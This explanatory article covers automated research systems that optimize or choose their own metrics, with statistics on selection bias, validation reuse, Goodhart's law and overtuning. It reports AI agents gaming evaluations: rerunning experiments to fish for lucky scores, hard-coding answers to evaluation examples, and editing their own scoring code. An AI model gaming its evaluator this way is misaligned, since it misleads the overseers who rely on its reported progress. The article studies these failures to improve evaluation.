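# Automated research systems that choose their own measures of progress

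## How automated research loops use metrics, and who sets them

An automated research system is software that proposes a method, tests it, and uses the result to decide what to test next, without a person directing each step. Machine learning suits these systems well because its experiments are programs and their results are usually numbers. Tools that tune models automatically have existed for more than a decade. Newer systems built on large language models (LLMs) do more of the research, in some cases through to writing the paper. All of them use a metric, a number that scores each result. Traditionally, a person chose the metric and the system was built to raise it. Some systems now choose, build or replace the metric that scores their own work, which makes it harder to tell whether a rising score means better research.

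### The loop and its data

Suppose an agent is improving a classifier that names the bird in a photograph. The current version gets 81.0% of a batch of photographs right. The agent proposes a change, such as a lower learning rate (the size of the adjustments a neural network makes as it learns), and trains a new classifier with it. The new classifier scores 81.6%, so the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Next it adds a layer to the network, gets 80.9%, and discards the layer. This cycle of proposing, training, scoring, and keeping or discarding is a research loop. The agent may repeat it a hundred times overnight, keeping only the changes that raise the score.

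The choice of photographs used for scoring matters as much as the formula. Researchers usually divide their data into three parts. The classifier learns from the training set, perhaps 8,000 photographs. It doesn't learn from the validation set, another 1,000, but its score on them determines what the loop keeps during the search. The held-out test set, the last 1,000, plays no part in the search or in choosing the winner.

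The third part, the held-out test, is needed because validation scores become less reliable as the loop keeps using them to choose changes. On 1,000 photographs, a rise from 81.0% to 81.6% is six more birds identified correctly, and a loop that makes a hundred such comparisons will keep some changes that only suit those particular photographs. The held-out test stays informative only while nobody acts on its results; once the loop does, the test becomes a second validation set. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a course text, gives the usual rule, which is never to use the final test score as feedback for another round of search.

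Agents that can read files and request results need a stricter split between training, validation and test data. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents rewrite their own code. The editing agent may see results only on the training data. The system uses the validation data to select which versions survive and keeps the test data out of the search.

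### AutoML, architecture search and research agents

AutoML is software that automatically chooses a machine-learning model and its settings. *Gradient-Descent Steps to Success over Mean Accuracy* (2026) describes it as a search over the elements of a machine-learning pipeline, including the learning algorithm, the features it uses and its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a person would otherwise fix before training. The search may be random, exhaustive over a grid, evolutionary, or guided by a statistical model that predicts which settings will do well. The tool returns the combination that performed best on validation data.

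Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a neural network's structure, including the number of layers, their width and how they connect. AutoKeras, one of the tools that *MorphingDB* (2025) surveys, searches over architecture patterns and ordinary hyperparameters together. Fully training every candidate network takes a great deal of computing, so many systems rank candidates by a proxy, a quicker measurement that stands in for the one people want. A typical proxy is accuracy after a few minutes of training. The quality of the search then depends on how closely the proxy's ranking matches the ranking after full training.

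An LLM research agent is a language model with tools that writes code, runs experiments and decides what to try next. The simplest well-known example is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public code repository with three files that matter. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, and nobody edits it during a run. The second holds the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions that the human writes. Every experiment trains a small language model for exactly five minutes, which allows about twelve experiments an hour. The only metric is validation bits per byte, which is roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on, so lower is better. There is no separate held-out test.

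The agent's freedom to rewrite code doesn't make it a better optimizer than older tools. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave nine methods the same autoresearch task, with 24 hours of computing and three repeats each. TPE, a standard tuning algorithm, lowered the score from about 0.991 to 0.9768 on average, and a code-editing agent running Claude Opus 4.6 lowered it to 0.9770. Repeats of either method differed by far more than the gap between the two, so the result is a tie. The classical methods searched over fourteen hyperparameters, including the network's depth, so tuning and architecture search overlap.

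AI scientist systems are research agents that take a project from idea to written paper. AI Scientist-v2, for instance, starts from an open machine-learning topic and runs a tree of experiments in four stages, carrying the best experiment of each stage into the next. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, notes that the system uses several signals to prune this tree: it marks a branch as faulty if its code crashes, and a model that reads images checks the figures. The system does not select experiments by a single metric that a person chose in advance.

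### Who sets the metric

Automated research systems can have four degrees of control over their metric. A system may optimize a metric that a person has fixed, pick one from a list, build the proxy or judge that produces the score, or replace the metric during a run.

Most systems still use a fixed metric. Autoresearch does, although only a written instruction keeps its agent away from the evaluation code. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses the same task and explicitly tells its agent not to modify the evaluation function. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, uses an evaluation function supplied by the user. Akhbari reviewed ten recent systems, including AlphaEvolve and AI Scientist-v2, and found that all ten keep their tasks fixed. Even EvoX, which rewrites its own search strategy when progress stalls, doesn't change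 how its programs are scored. However, a fixed task doesn't guarantee independent evaluation. Hugging Face's ml-intern, one of the ten systems Akhbari reviewed, has no separate scoring stage, and the agent interprets its own results.

AutoML mostly belongs with the fixed-metric systems too, because the user names the metric, but the tool chooses how to estimate it. AutoGluon, an open-source AutoML library, splits the data itself. In one example from its documentation, it sets aside 100 of 500 rows for validation, so each of those 100 rows accounts for one percentage point of accuracy. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) explains that Auto-sklearn 2.0 also selects the validation procedure, based on the characteristics of the dataset. It may, for example, use one fixed split or validate on several parts of the data in turn. The accuracy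 the user sees is an estimate, and its reliability depends on these choices, which the user may never see.

When the user doesn't name a metric, AutoGluon chooses one based on the type of problem, which is a mild form of picking from a list. For classification, it uses accuracy. If 95% of the bird photographs show sparrows, a classifier that always answers "sparrow" scores 95%. Accuracy is therefore a poor choice for rare birds, but AutoGluon's rule sets it before any results exist. An AI scientist system working from an open topic has more datasets and measures to choose from, and it may choose after seeing how its method does on several. It can then favor whichever measure makes the method look best.

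One reason to let a system build its own measure is that full benchmarks are slow and expensive to run after every change. Human researchers already make cheaper substitutes. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can make them too. Each of nine agents had three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and $100 for trial runs to produce a compact test suite that would score AI models as 14 established benchmarks do. The best suites put about 75% of model pairs in the same order as the benchmarks. Chance would give 50%, and disagreement among the benchmarks caps the figure at about 91%. A random sample of public questions, with quotas set by humans, got 68%. These pairs were distinct models, and successive versions of a single model would presumably score closer together and be harder to order. A loop that used such a measure to decide which changes to keep would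 get a fair number of its decisions wrong.

In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study from Meta's FAIR laboratory, Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent write whole benchmarks for other research agents and try to make them hard. Difficulty was therefore a metric, but impossible or broken tasks also produce low scores, so the team added judges to check that tasks were sound and solvable. In the one run without human direction, the models that attempted the finished benchmark scored between 80 and 90 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5, which had taken no part in the loop, scored 98, leaving almost no room to measure improvement. When a person supplied detailed instructions and source material for a benchmark on replies to peer reviewers, Opus 5 scored 65.9. The comparison is loose because the undirected agent also chose its own subject and ran only once, but it suggests that deciding what to measure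 is the weaker part of the agent's work.

Some systems replace the metric during a run. Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, argue that fixed objectives in science are imperfect proxies and that an optimizer will exploit their errors. In their system, SAGA, an inner loop searches for good designs under the current objectives. An outer loop of LLM agents examines the designs, proposes new objectives and turns them into scoring code. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) describes a similar system in which one agent writes new objective functions and another adjusts their weights.

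Some laboratory evidence supports SAGA. In a project on nanobodies (small antibody fragments), a composite score assembled by the system separated designs that bound their target from designs that didn't (p = 0.03). No single standard measure did so. The evidence is thin, since laboratory tests confirmed only three binders, but it is the right kind of evidence because the system could not redefine binding.

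Iacob and colleagues build a fixed point of this kind into the search. Their system freezes one evaluator for a stretch of the run, then tests rival evaluators on a fixed set of human or otherwise objective labels. A rival replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on those labels. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because keeping those scores would mix two different measures. If each evaluator's estimated score on the labels is within η of its exact score, the replacement's exact score can be at most 2η lower than its predecessor's. This guarantee covers only agreement with those labels. Agents in long runs have also replaced a saturated metric, one on which nearly everything already scores near the top, without any such procedure.

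### How a rising score can mislead

Akhbari writes *e* for the evaluator's score and *q* for the true quality of the work. The loop returns the attempt with the highest *e* and has no access to *q*, which in general nobody can compute. The gap |*e* − *q*| can widen in four ways while *e* rises.

A score can improve by chance. Training involves random choices, so the same recipe gives different scores from run to run, and a system can repeat it and keep the best score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, David Owen and Lynette Bye (2026) found that both agents they tested did this when given the task of inventing a training method. One of them, Fable 5, described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model).

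Overfitting is a gain that comes from quirks of the data used for scoring and disappears on new data. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that identifies Quran verses in speech transcripts. In each of the three runs with OpenAI's Codex, the agent wrote between 19 and 41 verse identifiers directly into the program, largely as memorized answers to the evaluation examples. Retraining the bird classifier with new random choices would reveal a lucky run but not overfitting, because a classifier fitted to those 1,000 validation photographs would keep scoring well on them.

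A metric can also fail to capture the purpose of the work, so that the score rises without any cheating but the work gets no more useful. Preventing the agent from changing the metric protects against tampering but also preserves any flaws in the metric. When Du and colleagues ran their optimizer on antibiotics with fixed objectives, predicted antibacterial activity went up but the molecules became less like workable drugs. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) calls the general problem "metric fixation" and reports that its agent could not alter the evaluation criteria and never questioned them.

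Lastly, the agent can interfere with the evaluator. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) left the scoring code where agents could edit it and asked only for a better score. Agents tried to change that code in half of the runs. The agents used TinyLlama and Qwen, open models much less capable than frontier models, so the figure is weak evidence about stronger systems.

### What different kinds of evidence can reveal

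Theory can quantify the effects of chance and overfitting under stated assumptions, but it doesn't show how often real systems meet those assumptions. Reanalysis of finished AutoML and NAS runs measures those effects on real data, as far as the original records allow. A controlled experiment can show what causes a system to choose one benchmark or result over another, though usually in a small and artificial setting.

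Held-out tests catch both chance results and overfitting. They are poor at catching a metric that misses the purpose, because the fresh data may share the flaw. Akhbari cites a project in which Claude agents searching for training methods found shortcuts in the datasets, such as favoring the most frequent answer in mathematics problems, that also worked on the held-out data. Logs are the best place to see interference or a change of metric as it happens, though a single dramatic log doesn't show how often either occurs. Outside checks, in which other people measure the result with their own instruments, can in principle expose all four problems, but they are slow and expensive, so they cover few results.

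Researchers test safeguards by running similar loops with and without them, which can show how much a safeguard helps if only one thing changes at a time. In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues added a held-out test and the memorizing stopped, but they had also changed three other things in the setup, so the study doesn't show which of the four changes was responsible.

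## What theory says about choosing by a score

When a research loop keeps whatever scores best, the winner's score usually overstates its true performance, even if nobody cheats. Probability theory gives the expected size of this error and shows how it can grow as the loop reuses its validation set. The theory is much less helpful when the metric measures the wrong thing.

### The winner's bias

Suppose a loop has 150 versions of the bird classifier, each of which would name 80% of birds correctly over an unlimited supply of photographs. The loop scores each version on a separate random sample of 400 photographs. Some samples are easier than others, so the scores scatter around 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The loop then reports the highest of the 150 scores.

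Each score is approximately 80 + 2Z, where Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest score is therefore 80 plus twice the largest of 150 draws. If Φ(z) is the probability that one draw falls below z, the probability that all 150 do is Φ(z)^150. This equals one half at z = 2.60, so half the time the winner's score is at least 5.2 points too high. Finding the average requires numerical integration, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* includes a lookup table that gives 2.65 for the largest of 150 draws. The winner's score is therefore 2 × 2.65 = 5.3 points too high on average. The loop would typically report about 85% for a classifier that gets 80% right.

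The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the average largest of k draws as roughly (0.2069 ln(ln k) + 0.942)^4. By that formula, multiplying the number of candidates by 100 would raise the bias from 5.3 points to 7.9. The number of photographs has a larger effect, since quadrupling it halves both the standard error and the bias.

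Real loops usually score every candidate on the same photographs. That reduces the bias, because an easy set raises all the scores together without affecting the ranking. If half the variance of the errors is common to all 150 versions, the bias falls to 5.3 × √½, or about 3.7 points.

Candidates in a real search also differ in quality, so the winner tends to be both better and luckier than the rest. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* how much of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. If true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation s, and their separate measurement errors have standard deviation r, the real fraction is s²/(s² + r²) on average. With s and r both at 2 points and 150 candidates, the winner scores about 7.5 points above the average candidate on the validation set, and half of that lead is luck. Picking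 the top scorer is still sensible here, but its score is likely to overstate its quality.

A loop that keeps only apparent improvements can still make its system worse while its log shows progress. Suppose a proposed change makes the system 2 points worse, and the comparison with the current version has a standard error of 2 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases chance has added about 3.1 points on average, so the log shows an average gain of about 1 point when the system got 2 points worse. If every proposal were like this, and the loop drew fresh validation data each time, true performance would fall by an average of about a third of a point per proposal.

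Hu and Tang tested their theoretical model on loops in which open Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. For changes accepted in the first round, the theory predicted that the measured gain would exceed the real one by an average of 9.0 points with 16 questions and 3.8 with 64. The observed averages were 9.1 and 3.2. Predictions for individual tasks were off by several points, so the agreement holds only on average. In the pre-registered runs, the loops' final scores exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

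### Why lucky reruns pay

By the same arithmetic, an agent can raise its best score by repeating an experiment. Suppose retraining the bird classifier with new random choices moves its score by a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the better of two runs will score 1.1 points above the recipe's mean, and the best of ten will score 3.1 points above it. If a new recipe is 1 point better than the old one, the agent can therefore still expect a higher score from the best of ten runs of the old recipe than from one run of the new one.

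Reruns also produce a score history that looks like progress. If all the runs are equally likely to score highest, the tenth has a one-in-ten chance of setting a new record, and the hundredth has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Adding the chances for every run after the first gives about four improvements for a loop that trains the same classifier a hundred times. A chart of the best score so far would rise quickly and then level off, much as it would in a real search with diminishing returns.

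Part of this gain is real, because some of the retrained models are better than others. Someone who only wants a good classifier may therefore be right to keep the best one, but it is a mistake to credit the gain to the recipe. If the new recipe had ten runs and the old one had a single run, the comparison favors the new recipe by about 3 points even if the two are equally good. Owen and Bye saw lucky reruns in practice, and Akhbari traces the incentive for them to evaluators that accept a score from a single run.

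### Reusing a validation set

The 150 classifiers in the first example existed before the loop scored any of them. For candidates like these, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a score can stray. If each example earns between 0 and 1, the probability that one candidate's average over n examples misses its true value by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). For M candidates, the probability that any of them misses by that much is at most M times as large. Setting the total equal to d and solving for ε gives a margin of error:

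ε = √( ln(2M/d) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of validation examples, M is the number of candidates, d is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and ln is the natural logarithm. With 5,000 examples, 150 candidates and d = 0.05, the margin is 2.9 points. With 95% probability, all 150 scores, including the winner's, are within 2.9 points of their true values.

This argument fails once the loop uses earlier scores to design later candidates, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. For example, a test might have 5,000 questions with two possible answers each and hidden labels. A program that never looks at the questions submits 1,000 lists of coin-flip answers and receives a score for each. The best list scores about 52.3% by luck. The program then takes the 500 or so lists that scored above 50% and answers every question by majority vote among them. The vote combines the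 lists' slight advantages, so it scores about 60% on these 5,000 labels, but it would score 50% on new ones.

The final list's score exceeds its true accuracy by 10 points because the program built the list from the scores of the others. If all 1,001 lists had been written in advance, the margin would have been 3.3 points. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on machine-learning competitions, notes that the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. If the submissions don't depend on earlier scores, the error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

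The formula also works when M counts the possible messages about the validation data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) states this version, which goes back to 2015 work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. Suppose the validation data can influence the final model only through a message chosen from a list of M possibilities, and the list was written before anyone saw the data. Then only M final models are possible, and each is determined without reference to the validation set. The margin √(ln(2M/d)/(2n)) therefore covers all of them, including the one the loop returns. This is a description-length bound. A message of b bits has 2^b possible values, so the margin depends on how many bits about the validation data reach the final model, and the number of experiments matters only if it changes that number of bits.

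### The Ladder mechanism

Blum and Hardt's Ladder limits the bits of information a leaderboard reveals by withholding most scores. The competition's organizer sets a step size, say 1 point. If a new submission beats the best score shown by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a whole number of steps. Otherwise it repeats the old best. If the leaderboard shows 81%, a classifier that scores 81.6% changes nothing, and one that scores 82.3% raises it to 82%. Because the leaderboard hides slight improvements, a competitor can't use it to pick out the coin-flip lists that scored slightly better.

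The proof counts the possible histories of the leaderboard. On a scale from 0 to 1 with step size η, the leaderboard can change only about 1/η times, so a short message can record each change and when it happened. A smaller step allows more changes and reveals more about the data, while a larger step makes the leaderboard coarser. The best step size gives an error of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) after k submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than order (log(k)/n)^(1/2), even if all k submissions are fixed in advance.

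The Ladder obtains this guarantee by keeping the displayed score close to the best true score so far, rather than giving every submission an accurate score. Under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can guarantee accurate scores from n test examples for many more than n² adaptively chosen submissions. The Ladder's weaker guarantee is enough for a loop that only needs to detect whether it has made progress.

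Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version that replies to each submission with one bit, which indicates whether the model beat the best so far. They allow 50 submissions and at most 7 improvements, with 5,000 validation examples, and divide d = 0.05 equally among the 7 improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. The second improvement could come at any of the 49 later submissions, so 49 histories can lead to it. About 14 million histories can lead to the seventh.

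| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The margin only doubles when the number of histories, M, grows 14-million-fold, because the margin depends on the square root of the logarithm of M. If the loop saw the exact score each time, each reply could take 5,001 values, and the same counting would give a margin of about 20 points. These are worst-case figures, and the researchers' experiments found much smaller errors. A tighter calculation is also possible for accuracies far from 50%. At about 94% accuracy on one image dataset, it shrinks the margin of 4.7 points either way to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above.

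*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same counting to guarantee that each accepted change is an improvement, which a narrow margin around each score doesn't do. The method returns only the decision to accept or reject, and divides the permitted error among all the histories that could have occurred. In the paper's test, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a forest-cover classifier in each of 200 rounds. Over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, accepting the best apparent gain led to about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no improvement on held-out data. The stricter method accepted about 96, all real improvements. Both ended about 7 points above the starting classifier, so in this test the false acceptances distorted the record of progress far more than the final result.

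### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

The same formula gives the margin when a system chooses among metrics. Suppose a system evaluates one finished classifier on 5,000 validation examples, using metrics that the researchers listed beforehand, each an average of numbers between 0 and 1. With a single metric and d = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(40)/10,000), or 1.9 points. If the list has ten metrics and the system may look at all of them and report the best, M is 10 and the margin is √(ln(400)/10,000), or 2.4 points. A list of a million metrics would raise it only to 4.2 points.

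The cost is higher for metrics that use only part of the data. Accuracy on a species with 50 photographs has n = 50, so its margin is 19 points alone and 24 points as the best of ten such metrics. Even then, the calculation is about chance alone. The error in a reported score has two parts:

validation score − true quality = (validation score − long-run score) + (long-run score − true quality)

The long-run score is what the model would get on the same metric with unlimited data. The bound limits the first bracket, which shrinks as n grows, but not the second. A system can therefore pick whichever metric favors its own method and still report a statistically sound number, which more photographs would only confirm.

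### Goodhart's law and the proxy-quality gap

Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", concerns the second bracket. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize them.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates are probably better players than average, but their skill is less exceptional than their height. The winner's bias works the same way, with chance making the correlation imperfect. Regressional Goodhart is the easiest mechanism to correct, since someone who knows how strong the correlation is can discount the score accordingly.

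In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves into a region where the usual correlation between the score and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary networks, accuracy after five minutes of training may predict final accuracy well. A search through thousands of unusual networks may find one that learns very fast for five minutes and then stops improving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same problem in learned evaluators, which become unreliable on outputs unlike those in their training data. Discounting the score won't fix this, because the correlation among ordinary candidates can't be used to predict what happens at the extremes.

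Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, good papers may contain more follow-up experiments because careful researchers run more of them. An agent that adds experiments to its paper raises the count without becoming more careful. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone games the proxy on purpose. The clearest example in a research loop is an agent that edits the code that scores it.

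El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, separate a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the metric's error distribution, meaning how likely very large errors are. Suppose one program in a thousand exploits a bug to score 100 while doing nothing useful, and the rest are useful and score around 80. A search that tests ten programs and picks the highest scorer will return a useful one 99% of the time. If it tests 5,000, it has a more than 99% chance of returning a useless one.

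Akhbari calls this effect an "overfitting tax". The more attempts a search ranks, the more likely the top one has a score that overstates its quality. Spreading a fixed number of attempts over more generations doesn't avoid the tax, which depends on the total. Akhbari's full definition of the proxy-quality gap is |ω(*e*) − ω(*q*)|. The score *e* and the true quality *q* may each have several dimensions, such as correctness, novelty and cost, and the function ω combines each one's dimensions into a single number. The choice of ω is part of the metric, since giving novelty more weight than correctness can change which paper ranks first.

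In a search, the size of the gap between score and true value matters less than how the gap varies between candidates. An evaluator that adds 5 points to every candidate's true score still ranks them all correctly, while a smaller gap can do more harm if it puts the wrong candidate first. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true order of preference.

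### When an average prefers the wrong candidate

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) call this kind of reversal an inversion. A candidate wins on the average score because it does better on most cases, but it does worse on a smaller group that matters.

For example, 900 of the bird classifier's 1,000 validation photographs show common species and 100 show owls, but the people who commissioned the classifier care about owls.

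| Version | Common birds correct (of 900) | Owls correct (of 100) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 738 | 72 | 81.0% |
| Candidate A | 756 | 60 | 81.6% |
| Candidate B | 741 | 72 | 81.3% |

A loop that uses only the last column keeps Candidate A, which correctly identifies 18 more common birds but 12 fewer owls. A held-out test with the same mix of birds would also rank A first, barring chance variation, because A has the highest average. When a group makes up a tenth of the data, a gain of 2 points everywhere else can offset a loss of up to 18 points in that group.

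Srinivasan and Paragiri's main case comes from a model that predicts how much land burns in different parts of the world. The model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. Because the same formula applies everywhere, lowering the predictions for those regions can also lower them for the boreal forests of the far north, which do burn. An agent running GPT-5.5 produced an aggressive and a gentler version of one such correction. The aggressive version had the higher global score, 0.6774 against 0.6767, but its score in the boreal regions fell by 0.086, while the gentler version's fell by 0.004. A separate program, which used a second copy of GPT-5.5 as a judge, rejected the aggressive version because of the regional scores and accepted the gentler one.

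The other runs give weaker support. In one, an agent working without the separate program found a useful mechanism but still made the model worse in the boreal regions. Across the runs, almost every serious candidate had a global score within noise of the starting model's, so the score couldn't be used to pick the best one. In another run, the program sent the agent back to search further, and the original model was kept.

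This result is an existence proof, as the researchers say. The inversion appears cleanly in a single run, on a task where the conflict between regions was easy to foresee. The global scores differ by only 0.0007, which the researchers consider within noise, so the average was closer to uninformative than to wrong. A loop that always picks the higher score would still have chosen the damaging version.

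Measuring groups separately makes chance a problem again. With 100 owls, the standard error of owl accuracy is about 4.5 points, and a system that checks fifty small groups will find some whose accuracy appears to have fallen. Someone has to decide beforehand which groups matter and collect enough data on them.

### Where real loops break the assumptions

The bounds require validation examples drawn independently and at random from the situations where people will use the model. A thousand photographs taken in one park on one weekend carry less information than a thousand independent examples would, and none about other parks. The examples must also be new to the agent. Bertran and colleagues point out that a language model may have memorized validation data during its original training, which would give the agent information that their count of bits leaves out.

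The count of possible messages must also include any other information the agent gets from the data. Autoresearch returns an exact score after every experiment, which is far more than one bit. The Codex agents that wrote answers to the evaluation examples into their program had more than scores, and the number of messages they could have received is too large for the bound to be useful.

The Ladder's simplest form assumes one account per competitor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. Akhbari describes a project in which nine Claude agents submitted to the same scoring service and shared their findings in a forum. If each agent had its own Ladder, the same accuracy guarantee would require about nine times as many examples.

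The limits on submissions and improvements must also be set before the run. Choosing them afterwards to fit what happened invalidates the calculation, and a loop that runs until someone stops it has no limits to enter. Sun and colleagues allow for an open-ended run by giving each later round a smaller share of the permitted error. Later changes therefore need stronger evidence, even though real improvements often get smaller as a system gets better.

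The margin of 2.4 points assumes that every metric was listed in advance, so it doesn't apply to a metric that the system writes during the run. If the system can write any definition up to 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are so many possible metrics that the margin grows to about 24 points. Such a system could define its metric as accuracy on the photographs its current method got right, and report 100%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids reusing evaluation data by freezing each candidate before anyone collects the sample used to evaluate it. Freezing the metric at the same time would also prevent the system from fitting the metric to the results, but this approach requires new data for every candidate.

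## Reanalyses of AutoML and neural architecture search

Researchers have published logs of many AutoML and NAS searches, with a validation score and a test score for every candidate. Anyone can replay such a search, pick the candidate with the best validation score at each step, and look up its test score. Enough replays show how often choosing by validation score misses the best candidate on the test, and how much lower the chosen candidate's test score is. The replays can't show what an LLM research agent would do, because the software behind these logs could only choose settings or network structures from ranges that people had defined. It couldn't write its own code, read the validation answers or change the scoring.

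### Measuring overtuning

Overtuning occurs when a tuning tool gives up its current pick, the configuration (set of hyperparameters) with the best validation score so far, for one that looks better in validation but does worse on new data. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define the amount as:

overtuning = test error of the current pick − lowest test error of any pick so far

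Suppose a tool that is tuning the bird classifier makes three picks in turn.

| Pick | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| Second | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Third | 83.0% | 81.5% |

The third pick has a test error of 18.5% and the second has 18.0%, so overtuning is 0.5 points. The second pick improved on the first by 2 points, so the third loses a quarter of that gain. Schneider and colleagues call this fraction relative overtuning. At a value of 1, the search has lost everything it gained, and above 1, its final pick is worse than its first.

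The third pick's validation score is also 1.5 points above its test score. Schneider and colleagues call this gap meta-overfitting and consider it less important, since tuning uses the scores mainly to rank configurations. Tuning can still be worthwhile when it leads to overtuning. In their example, a search overtunes by 0.02 and ends with a test error of 0.22, far below the 0.35 of an untuned model.

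The replayed searches came from seven published collections. One of these, FCNet, holds all 62,208 configurations of a small neural network on four regression datasets. TabZilla covers up to 176 classification datasets but has only about 29 random configurations per search, and PD1 covers deep-learning tasks with more than a thousand configurations each. All the searches in this part of the study were random or went through a fixed grid, so later candidates didn't depend on earlier scores.

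In about 60% of the searches counted, the final pick was also the best the search had made. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70% of searches and below 1 in 90%. In the other 10%, the final configuration did worse on the test than the first one tried. The FCNet collection shows almost no overtuning, while in TabRepo and one other collection more than half the searches overtuned, and more than 15% did so severely. The overall percentages therefore depend on which collections contributed the most searches.

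These figures leave out the 38.5% of searches in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because relative overtuning is unstable when the gain is close to zero. This may understate overtuning, since some of the excluded searches may be among the worst. If a search's first pick was its best, later picks could not improve on it and could be worse. The formula also subtracts the lowest of several measured test errors, which tends to be lower than the true error and so inflates overtuning. Some of the measured overtuning must therefore be noise in the test scores, especially where the test set is small.

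### What makes overtuning more likely

To look for causes of overtuning, Schneider and colleagues used the collection of searches that varied the conditions most systematically. Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, had tuned four kinds of model on ten binary classification problems. They varied the metric, the amount of data and the validation method, and held out 5,000 rows of each dataset for testing. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 of these searches, each with 500 random configurations. Its coefficients convert to the following changes in the odds of overtuning.

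| Change | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Linear model (Elastic Net) to neural network | 3.3 |
| Linear model to boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 3.8 |
| Linear model to boosted decision trees (CatBoost) | 5.0 |
| One validation split to five random splits | 0.77 |
| One validation split to five-fold cross-validation | 0.75 |
| One validation split to five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.62 |
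| 500 rows of data to 1,000 | 0.76 |
| 500 rows of data to 5,000 | 0.53 |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so multiplying them by 0.62 lowers a 50% chance to 38%. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts, trains five models that each leave out a different part, and averages their scores on the parts they left out. Every row then counts once toward the score, whereas with one split of 500 rows, the score depends on only 100 of them.

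In the fitted model, the odds of overtuning roughly double over the first 250 configurations searched and then hardly change. This fits with the winner's bias growing slowly as the number of candidates increases. Replacing accuracy with log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, made overtuning somewhat more common but less than half as severe when it occurred.

In theory, reusing a validation set is riskier when earlier scores guide later candidates. Schneider and colleagues tested this with Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model of the scores so far guides the search. Two such optimizers, HEBO and SMAC3, raised the odds of overtuning by 9% and 21% compared with random search. When overtuning occurred, however, it was about a quarter less severe, possibly because the statistical model smooths out some of the noise in the scores. Schneider and colleagues also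 summarize a study of 64 datasets by Schröder and colleagues, in which Bayesian optimization produced a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search, but slightly better test results. So in ordinary tuning, adapting to earlier scores seems to inflate the reported score more than it harms the final choice. An optimizer that adjusts a few settings has far fewer ways to exploit a validation set than an agent that can write any program.

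### Remedies, and why reshuffling can help

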